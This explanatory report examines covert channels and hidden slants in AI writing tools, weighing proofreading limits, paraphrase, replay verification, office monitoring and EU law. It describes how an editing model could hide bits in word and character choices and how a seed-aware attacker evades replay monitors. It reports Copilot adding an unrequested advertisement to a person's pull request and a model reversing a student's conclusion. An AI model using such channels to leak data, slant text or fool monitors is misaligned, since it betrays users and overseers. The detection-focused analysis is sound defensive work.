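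The idea comes from computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. Unlike bad work, which produces wrong results, a leak usually leaves no sign. For example, the program can encode the customer's data in the bill for the service, because the owner must get a copy. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To cut it to zero, the customer has to work out the bill from published specifications, and the owner can only accept or refuse it. Lampson also required that the program remember nothing between calls, which would prevent a writing tool from hiding one client's draft in its edits to another's.

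Closing every channel can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting capacity as a less demanding alternative. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense included numerical limits in its criteria for trusted computer systems. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Rates below one bit per second are acceptable in most settings, but the system should be able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. The guideline allows some leakage because tighter limits often slow the system for its legitimate users.

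Even a covert channel that carries one bit per second can leak 86,400 bits a day, enough for 337 encryption keys of 256 bits. Moskowitz and Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory argued that capacity alone is a poor measure of the danger, and proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. They also thought that covert channels were impossible to eliminate fully from many practical systems.

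Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built a network firewall with an active warden, which alters messages as they pass. The warden was meant to reduce each message to its "minimal requisite fidelity", which is good enough for the user but destroys hidden communication. Internet protocols have strict specifications, so the warden can close some channels in them completely. Images have no such specification, so the warden can alter them only as far as viewers will tolerate. Edited documents fall between the two, because character codes follow strict rules but word choice does not. Some covert channels adjust automatically to get past a new filter (*Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens*, 2021), so a filter that lists permitted forms is safer than one that lists forbidden ones.

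Cryptographers have studied a similar threat from devices that leak their users' secrets. In what Young and Yung called kleptography, the maker of an encryption device plants a public key in it. The device uses this key to encrypt the secrets it leaks, and only the maker's private key can decrypt them. Someone who takes the device apart can find the public key but still can't read the leaks.

Ordinary encryption uses random numbers, which a subverted program can replace with a hidden message. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, therefore favoured schemes that allow only one valid output at each step. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, instead proposed a firewall that sits between the user's computer and the outside world and scrambles the program's choices by adding fresh randomness to outgoing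 messages. The firewall holds none of the user's secrets, and a user can chain several together and be safe if at least one works correctly.

Both remedies have counterparts in editing. A fixed rule can remove a choice, and a second model can scramble it by restating the passage. But two sentences seldom mean exactly the same thing, whereas a cipher can have many outputs that decrypt to the same message.

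### One document, five steps

Suppose a tool proofreads a 500-word draft with 12 mistakes. Eight have one correct fix and four have two equally good ones. The tool can leave at most one mistake uncorrected without raising suspicion. It can also make up to 30 optional changes, such as swapping a synonym or adding a comma. Each of the 499 gaps between words can hold an ordinary or a no-break space, and each of six apostrophes can be straight or curly.

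The characters can carry 505 bits and the optional changes can carry 30. The tool can correct all the mistakes in 2⁴ = 16 ways. It can leave one of the eight simple mistakes uncorrected in 8 × 16 = 128 ways, or one of the other four in 4 × 8 = 32 ways. That makes 176 possibilities, or about 7.5 bits. These figures are upper limits because they assume that every combination is available and equally likely.

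| After this step | Bits open to the editing tool | Bits open to a second model |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 542 | – |
| Standard characters and spacing | 37 | – |
| Only edits that fix a named fault | 7.5 | – |
| Fixed rule for choosing the fix | 3.7 | – |
| Second model restates the passage | 0 | 500 |
| Seed fixed and restatement replayed | 0 | 13–20 |

The last two rows depend on further assumptions, explained below.

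### Characters, named faults and fixed rules

The easiest step is to normalise characters and spacing, which means replacing equivalent forms with one standard form. A short program can make every apostrophe straight and every space ordinary, and delete invisible characters. In the example, this removes 505 of the 542 bits. A program that also standardised the date format would have made all eight versions of Claude Code's date line identical. This kind of program doesn't change wording, word order or the choice of punctuation marks.

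Readers lose little from this. Where a no-break space is useful, as in "$8.7 billion", the program can insert one by a public rule, which preserves the typography without leaving the choice to the tool. The program must also leave accents in names and symbols in formulas unchanged.

The second step is to accept only edits that fix a named fault. The tool submits each change with a reason, such as "subject and verb disagree". A separate checker confirms that the draft has this fault and that the edit changes nothing else. This removes the 30 optional changes.

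This step also does more than the other four to prevent a slant. A tool cannot change "said" to "claimed" if "said" was correct. The checker should also have rejected the edit by Claude Haiku that reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars, since no grammatical error required it. But the tool could still correct mistakes in one party's quotations and leave those in the other's. The user also loses suggestions that improve correct sentences, which may be the main reason for using the tool.

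In the third step, a published rule chooses between equally good fixes. The rule might choose the fix that changes the fewest characters and break ties alphabetically. Anyone can then work out the correct edit from the draft, much as Lampson's customer works out the bill. The tool can still correct everything or leave any one of the 12 mistakes uncorrected, and these 13 possibilities can carry 3.7 bits. A second checker that found ten of the 12 mistakes would leave only three possibilities, or 1.6 bits.

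A fixed rule makes prose more uniform, and sometimes worse, because it picks the same word whether or not it suits the sentence. The harm grows with the number of words the rule treats as interchangeable. The list of equivalents can also introduce a slant. If the list pairs "said" with "claimed" and the rule always picks "claimed", every quotation will sound doubtful. Because the list is public, people can see the slant and object to it.

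At 3.7 bits per document, leaking a 256-bit key takes 70 documents, whereas the unrestricted tool could hide two such keys in one document. But if 10,000 employees of a large organisation each edit one document an hour, the tool can still leak about 10 bits per second in total, ten times what the Defense Department's guideline accepts in most settings. Any limit should therefore apply to the whole installation, not to each user.

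### Restating by a second model

Named faults and fixed rules don't suit a tool that rewrites whole passages, because few of its choices correct a mistake. An organisation could instead have an independent model paraphrase the rewritten passage.

The table gives the first tool's capacity as zero, on the assumption that the second model keeps the meaning but none of the first tool's wording. But the second model then chooses all the words, and at one bit per word it has room for 500 bits, compared with the 3.7 bits removed. Restating a proofread document therefore makes sense only if the organisation trusts the second model much more than the first. There is a stronger case for restating a passage that the first tool rewrote, because that tool already had about 500 bits of choice in the wording. The second model should come from a different supplier, and it should not see the user's profile,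 so that its choices cannot depend on the profile.

In practice some patterns survive rewording. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, tested several watermarks on texts from two open models. They paraphrased marked and unmarked texts and measured how well a detector with the key could still distinguish them. The figures show how much of its advantage over guessing the detector kept:

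| Watermark | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, keyed to the previous few words | 43% | 32% |
| Keyed to the meaning of the preceding text | 76% | 81% |
| One fixed list of favoured words | 92% | 93% |

Changing a word also disrupts the SynthID-Text watermark in the next few words. A watermark based on a fixed list of words survives paraphrasing better because the paraphrase reuses many of the same words, and the detector only counts them. A sender who expects rewording can likewise choose a pattern that rewording preserves. For instance, the choice of examples or the order of arguments could carry a message, and a faithful paraphrase keeps both.

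In theory, neither side is guaranteed to succeed. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn showed that a sender can, in principle, keep a message both secret and readable when a warden alters the text. Li and Craver (2011) found in *A square-root law for active wardens* that the warden has the advantage when no secret key protects the channel, such as when two parties are still trying to agree on one. The number of changes needed to break such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length, so spreading the message over a longer text makes it more fragile.

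Restating also harms the writing and removes much of the user's own phrasing. Raschka, discussing Claude's watermark, notes that rewording a text with another model could make it worse because the model has to replace many words.

A second model that restates the text faithfully keeps any slant in the substance, and it may add its own. The model families that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had largely similar biases, so the second model may well slant the text in the same direction as the first. An auditor should therefore compare the user's draft with the final text, after both models have worked on it.

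### Replaying the model's choices

The fifth step lets the model choose its words but fixes the randomness in advance. A program's random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Given the same text and seed, the same model should choose the same words again, so auditors can run a trusted copy to check whether the server returned the words it should have.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, designed to stop a compromised server from smuggling out a model's weights in its answers. A trusted log records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate machine then checks a secret random sample. It feeds each finished answer to the model and checks every position in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating the answer again.

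Replays do not match perfectly, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* cites a test in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable word, and gave 80 different answers. But when the server and verifier share a seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens match. The verifier checks each token against the text the server returned, so one mismatch does not cause others.

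Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of tokens still allow a choice, usually between two options. On one Qwen model, their detector left an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity, so a theft that took one day would take more than 200. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent.

In the worked example, the 500-word restatement is about 650 tokens long. If two options remain possible for 2 per cent of those tokens, the second model's room for a hidden pattern falls from 500 bits to 13. Exact replay would remove those 13 bits too. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of Nvidia chip matched exactly, but that a different type of chip gave slightly different numbers.

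The user or a trusted server should choose the seed, since the seed can carry a message too. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) describes a sender who encodes secret bits in the seed and lets the model write normally. A receiver who can replay the same context recovers the seed from the text.

Small mismatches are so common that the verifier has to pool them across answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models. Only 0.40 to 1.75 per cent of tokens failed to match, but 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm triggered by any mismatch would be useless. They therefore gave more weight to mismatches where one word had scored clearly above the rest, because rounding seldom changes the choice unless the top words are nearly tied. They pooled the answers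 with an anytime-valid test, which kept the risk of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent as long as later traffic resembled the calibration data.

The test caught an attacker who did not know the seed in every simulated run, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide bits only in near-ties and was much harder to catch. On the model Qwen3-32B, the test caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. At about 280 tokens per answer, those 250 answers could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight encryption keys. At the same rate, the 650-token restatement could carry 20 bits, the upper figure in the table.

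Replay checks whether the server ran the approved model correctly, not whether that model is free of hidden patterns. Rinberg and colleagues exclude models that leak by design. If training has built a hidden message into the weights, as in the compromised models that Westphal and colleagues studied, the trusted copy will reproduce it and the check will pass. The same is true of a trained-in slant. The table's last row therefore holds only if the second model's weights contain neither.

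The method does not reduce writing quality, but somebody has to log private drafts and run a trusted copy of the model. A vendor or an organisation that runs an open model can do this, but an ordinary customer of an online tool cannot.

### The conflict with declared watermarks

A process that removes unknown messages can also damage a legitimate watermark. Carmona and colleagues note that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now watermark their models' text. In the researchers' tests, a paraphrase removed 57 to 68 per cent of SynthID-Text's signal. A filter without the watermark's keys cannot remove an undeclared pattern while preserving the watermark. Fixed rules also weaken the watermark, though to a lesser extent, because they remove random choices it would have used.

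A sturdier watermark can be easier to forge, which makes it poor evidence of where a text came from. In tests by Carmona and colleagues, the detector accepted 87 to 100 per cent of forgeries for the two watermarks that survived paraphrasing best, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for SynthID-Text. Their own design, a compromise, lost 53 to 60 per cent of its signal under the most damaging edit, and the detector accepted 33 to 56 per cent of forgeries under the most successful attack.

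Two of the five steps can leave a declared watermark intact. Standardising characters does not affect Claude's watermark, which contains no hidden characters. Replay still works because the watermark only changes where the random numbers come from. A verifier with the watermark key could recompute each choice, and any further pattern the server added would show up as mismatches. The provider would have to trust the verifier with the key.

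If an organisation restates text, the last model in the chain can add the declared mark after the earlier patterns are gone, which leaves only one keyed component to check. The organisation could also record the use of AI outside the wording. For supported image files, Anthropic attaches a signed note to the metadata, which anyone with a suitable tool can read. A similar note on a document would not use any of the free choices in the wording, but it would be lost when someone copied the text into another file, and it might not satisfy a law that requires a mark in the text itself.

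## What can be monitored in a deployed writing tool

An organisation that lets a writing tool make optional edits has to monitor them. What it can find depends on which texts and settings it can access, and on whether a pattern repeats in a form people can search for.

### GitHub Copilot's tips

In March 2026, software developer Zach Manson found a case that was very easy to detect. A colleague had asked Copilot, the AI assistant on Microsoft's code-sharing site GitHub, to correct a typo in one of Manson's pull requests (a proposed change to a software project). Copilot fixed the typo but also added a line to the pull request's written description recommending Raycast, another company's productivity app, as a way to start Copilot tasks.

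Manson published a screenshot on 30 March. According to TechSpot (2026), Manson at first suspected corrupted training data, instructions hidden in the text Copilot read, or a stunt by Raycast. Manson had not known that Copilot could edit another user's description. Several people in the Hacker News discussion *Copilot edited an ad into my PR* also blamed Raycast, but a Raycast employee replied that the company had learned of the tips from that discussion.

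Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reported that a search found the sentence in more than 11,000 pull requests. The underlying text of these pull requests also contained a comment that browsers do not display, "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS", which pointed to Copilot as the source. heise online's *Advertisement or tip?* cites a report by the news site Neowin that 1.5 million pull requests contained similar tips for products such as Slack, Microsoft Teams and several code editors.

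A Hacker News commenter objected that the 1.5 million figure came from pull requests Copilot had created itself, whereas Manson's was written by a person and then edited by Copilot. The figure therefore does not show how often Copilot altered a person's writing. Another commenter traced the tips back to May 2025, about ten months before the complaint.

Tim Rogers, Copilot's principal product manager, said that the tips were meant to teach developers new ways to use the tool, and called them "the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, wrote on X that the tips had been acceptable in Copilot's own pull requests but became "icky" once Copilot could work on any pull request that mentioned it, a change GitHub had announced on 24 March. In a statement to Windows Latest (2026), Woodward denied that GitHub had advertisements or planned any, and blamed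 "a programming logic issue" for showing a tip in the wrong place. These accounts are compatible if GitHub wrote the tips deliberately but put them in human pull requests by mistake. GitHub has since removed the tips.

The tips were easy to find because they were public and all used the same sentence. Thousands of developers would not independently write the same recommendation for Raycast, so nobody needed a statistical test. Once one person became suspicious, a single search found the other cases.

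A keyed pattern only affects where common words such as "begin" and "start" appear, so investigators have no unusual phrase to search for and the user has nothing odd to report. A slant is also hard to search for, because someone who looked up every "claimed" on a news site could not tell which ones a tool had substituted for "said".

### What each party can see

The people who could look for a pattern have access to very different evidence:

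| Party | Evidence available | Feasible tests | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single user | Own drafts and edits | Compare versions, list unusual characters, search for odd phrases | Faint patterns, differences between users |
| Employer with edit logs | Before-and-after pairs from all staff | Pooled tests by topic and team, a trusted tool run on the same drafts | Keyed messages, patterns tied to the employer itself |
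| Vendor | Drafts, edits, instructions, model weights, declared keys | Replay, probes of the model, removal of one instruction at a time, comparison of customers | Habits nobody thought to test, messages planted under someone else's key |
| Platform that publishes the text | Finished posts, and drafts only if it supplies the tool | Phrase searches, changes in word use over time | Which posts a tool edited, and what their authors first wrote |
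| Outside researcher | Public text and edits of drafts they submit | Paired audits, keyless watermark tests, changes to a test profile | Behaviour that appears only for real customers |
| Regulator | Complaints, and records it has legal power to demand | Inspection of documents and software, use of official detectors | Patterns that break no rule, or that nobody has reported |

A single user can recognise an insertion they did not ask for, as Manson did, but has too little text for a pooled test. Detecting a two-point shift with an expected z-score of 5 requires 15,625 choices. Someone who edits six documents a day, with ten free choices in each, would need 260 working days to collect that many.

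An employer can reach that number quickly and also compare teams, topics and dates. But comparing staff with each other won't reveal whether the tool treats everyone at the company differently from its other customers. For that, the employer would need results from another organisation, or from test accounts that do not mention the company's name.

The vendor has the most evidence, but outsiders have to trust what it reports, and the vendor may be the one hiding the pattern. A vendor can help by publishing the tool's instructions. X did this for Grok's "Explain this post" feature, which let outside researchers trace a slant to one guideline.

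A platform that supplies its own writing tool can see both the draft and the published text. LinkedIn could do this while it offered to improve users' posts. A platform that receives only finished posts can detect a sudden rise in a phrase, but the rise may come from people choosing the phrase themselves rather than from a writing tool.

Researchers can run better-controlled experiments than an employer can, because they choose the drafts, but the tool may not treat their test accounts like real customers' accounts. In the EU, Regulation 2019/1020, the general law on product checks, lets authorities demand technical documents, data and access to embedded software. They can do so only to check whether a product complies with the law, so they still need a rule that the pattern might break.

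### A practical programme

An employer, perhaps working with an outside researcher, can do most of the useful monitoring without the vendor's help. The first step is to log each edit, including the draft, the version the tool returned and the version the user kept, along with the date, the model version, the instructions and the user's settings. The date matters because a model can change without changing its name. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, acquired a watermark between September and November 2026. The log should preserve the underlying text as well as the displayed page, because Copilot's hidden comment did not appear on the page.

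The employer should also submit the same standard documents at regular intervals and whenever the vendor announces an update. If the set has 200 documents with ten free choices each, and the tool edits every document 16 times, each round gives 32,000 choices. A two-point change between rounds would then have an expected z-score of about 5, or slightly more if some of the choices are usually lopsided. A vendor that recognised the standard set could make the tool behave well on it, so each round should also include fresh documents submitted through ordinary accounts.

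The same set can show whether the tool responds to irrelevant facts in the user's settings, such as the employer or time zone, if the auditor changes one fact at a time. Some patterns depend on two facts together. The Claude Code markers appeared only for users with a custom server address, so changing the time zone on a standard connection would not have revealed them. After testing single facts, the auditor should test pairs that might interact. Six yes-or-no facts make a manageable 15 pairs, but many settings have too many combinations to test them all.

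Comparing different vendors' tools can reveal a habit that only one product has. The comparison is less useful for detecting a slant, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families had largely similar biases. Two products may also run on the same model, in which case agreement between them proves little.

The last part of the programme is to inspect the software on the user's machine. A technician can compare each new release with the previous one, record what the program sends to the vendor, and list every character in its messages. This would have caught the Claude Code markers, which a log of edited documents would have missed. Inspecting the software cannot reveal a pattern that the model produces on the vendor's servers.

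### How long detection takes in one office

Suppose 500 staff edit 3,000 documents a day between them, and each document has ten free choices. That gives the auditor 30,000 choices a day. An honest tool would pick each of two options half the time, and the auditor tests one known, fixed pattern:

| Pattern | Relevant choices per day | Choices needed for z = 5 | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 2 points in every choice | 30,000 | 15,625 | 0.5 |
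| Shift of 0.2 points in every choice | 30,000 | 1,562,500 | 52 |
| Shift of 2 points in one synonym pair, found in one document in ten | 300 | 15,625 | 52 |

The number of choices needed is (5 ÷ 2*d*)², where *d* is the shift written as a fraction. A shift one tenth as large requires 100 times as many choices. A pattern confined to one rare choice can take just as long to detect, even if it is ten times as strong, because most of the office's documents contain no evidence about it.

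An office that would accept weaker evidence can get a warning sooner. An anytime-valid test with a 5 per cent risk of ever raising a false alarm would take about an eighth of a day to detect the two-point shift and about 12 days to detect the 0.2-point shift, assuming the auditor sized the bets for the shift in question. If the auditor tests thousands of patterns, the alarm threshold has to be higher.

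These times also assume that the choices are independent. If the honest rate varies between members of staff as much as it did between authors in the earlier example, one person's work counts as at most 100 independent choices, and the whole office's as at most 50,000. Detecting the two-point shift then takes about three-quarters of a day instead of half a day. The expected z-score for the 0.2-point shift levels off at about 0.9 and never reaches the threshold.

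Running a trusted tool on the same drafts largely removes this limit, but its edits add some chance variation. With one trusted edit per draft, detection can take up to twice as long as the table shows, or about one day for the larger shift and 104 days for the smaller. The smaller shift is still detectable, as long as the trusted tool is a fair reference.

None of this helps against a keyed pattern. The office would need less than four days to produce the 110,000 choices that could in principle identify a 128-bit key, but searching for the key would still be impossible. A sender could hide up to 30,000 bits a day, enough for 117 encryption keys of 256 bits.

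### The privacy cost of edit logs

An organisation may keep a log of before-and-after pairs to detect leaks, but this log is more sensitive than a folder of finished documents. It includes names the author removed, accusations they softened and opinions they decided not to express. Managers could use it to watch their staff, and an intruder could steal it.

Testing the tool on standard documents doesn't expose anyone's private writing. For real documents, a program on each employee's computer can count the relevant choices and then delete the text. The employer receives a daily total, such as the number of times the tool chose A.

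The disadvantage of keeping only counts is that the auditor can check only the features chosen beforehand. If someone later suspects a pattern in semicolons, a count of synonyms will not help. A reasonable compromise is to keep full pairs for a short period, or only from volunteers, and use them to look for possible patterns. Once the auditor has written down a precise hypothesis, the program can test it by counting that feature in new documents from other staff, without storing their drafts.

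Totals can still expose individuals, especially in small teams. In a team of three, two members can subtract their own figures from the total to find the third person's. Adding random noise to the total prevents this. Differential privacy, the standard behind Han and Hashimoto's watermark, provides a way to choose how much noise to add.

In the office example, one person makes 60 choices a day, so they can change the daily total by at most 60. With the usual method and a privacy setting of ε = 1, the noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of about 85. The daily total for a tool with no hidden pattern already varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 87, so the added noise roughly doubles the variance and the time needed for detection. Detecting the two-point shift then takes about one day, and detecting the 0.2-point shift takes about 102 days.

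This arrangement requires someone to compute the true total before adding the noise. If staff do not trust anyone to do that, each computer can randomise its own reports. With ε = 1 for each choice, the computer reports the truth 73 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The auditor then needs 4.7 times as much data as in the original example, which takes about 2.4 days to collect for the larger shift and 244 days for the smaller one.

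The noisy total protects one person's choices for only one day, and the randomised reports protect only one choice at a time. Each further report reveals a little more, so the employer should limit how much is revealed over the whole monitoring period. Sorting employees' drafts by the opinion they express creates a record of their politics, so test documents are usually a better way to check for political slant.

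### The EU's marking duty

None of the EU's main AI rules specifically requires a vendor to disclose a hidden channel. The closest is Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated text in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market at that date since 2 December 2026.

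Under the European Commission's 2026 guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, a mark of AI origin does not comply if there is no way to detect it, so a vendor that relies on a watermark must provide a way to check for it. The vendor does not have to list anything else the tool's wording might encode. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

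Many small edits fall outside the duty. The Act exempts tools to the extent that they assist with standard editing, which under the guidelines includes spelling, grammar and minor stylistic corrections. Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning needs a mark. If one tool does both, the exemption still covers its minor corrections. The guidelines also exclude source code and text that passes only between machines. The duty would not have exposed the Claude Code markers, because they were not in the model's output.

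A vendor can mark more than the law requires. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* points out that a press office could put an AI mark on a human-written release by asking Claude to clean it up.

The guidelines state that marking should concern how the content came about, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for marking. A watermark containing a hidden user number would be hard to reconcile with that. However, the marking duty would not necessarily expose the number, because a detector for the public mark could ignore it.

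National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty. The EU's AI Office does so when the same company provides both the tool and its underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

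### The transparency code and access to detectors

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing is voluntary and adds no obligations beyond the Act. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories to the section on marking and detection include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

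The code leaves gaps that matter for light editing. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* reports that the code exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, from watermarking. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that tools for detecting AI text after someone has removed its watermark remain optional because the methods are not yet mature.

Signatories to the code must in principle offer detection free of charge, and the law firm Freshfields says that market surveillance authorities get free access without volume limits. But the detectors most relevant to a writing tool are those that find watermarks in free-form text, and the code restricts these to specialists because they are less reliable than other methods, according to PLMJ, another law firm.

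Anthropic offers its text watermark detector as a private preview. Those eligible include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected businesses can also use it if they need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. An ordinary user who is suspicious of a writing tool does not qualify just by being a customer.

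Access to the detector would help an auditor interpret a keyless test. If the test finds preferences that change with the preceding words, but the detector finds no mark in long, unedited samples from the same tool, the auditor should look for another cause, such as an undeclared key or a natural habit of the model. Finding the declared mark would not rule out a second key.

### Manipulation, platforms and personal data

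Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

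A hidden message does not normally meet these conditions, because it has no effect on ordinary readers. A strong slant in financial or medical advice might meet them. A shift of a few hundredths in the opinion a post expresses probably would not, even if the same tool edited millions of posts, because significant harm to anyone would be hard to show. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU legislation may be insufficient for AI that shapes opinion on this scale. Article 5 bans certain uses but does not require anyone to disclose a slant.

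The Digital Services Act gives researchers more help, but only with very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and publish reports on what they did. A platform that knew its writing tool slanted political posts would have to treat the slant as a possible risk, but the Act does not require it to disclose every hidden channel.

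Under Article 40, approved researchers can request a platform's internal data to study such risks. They must apply through a national authority, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. For a writing tool built into a large social network, they could ask for before-and-after pairs, or for counts if the pairs are too sensitive. The platform can seek changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. These rights do not cover a separate writing tool that a company buys for its office.

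EU data protection law comes closer to requiring disclosure of a hidden message. An organisation that collects personal data generally has to tell people what it uses the data for and who receives it. If a writing tool secretly encoded a user's identity or location for its vendor, the vendor would normally have to disclose that use. This duty would not cover a message that contained only a company's product plans.

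Consumer law may also apply. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. A consumer could argue that deliberately slanted editing is such a characteristic, but this would be harder to argue for a faint pattern that does not affect the quality of the text. The directive protects consumers, so an employer would usually have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which could require the vendor to declare every intentional pattern, give notice of model changes and allow an independent audit.
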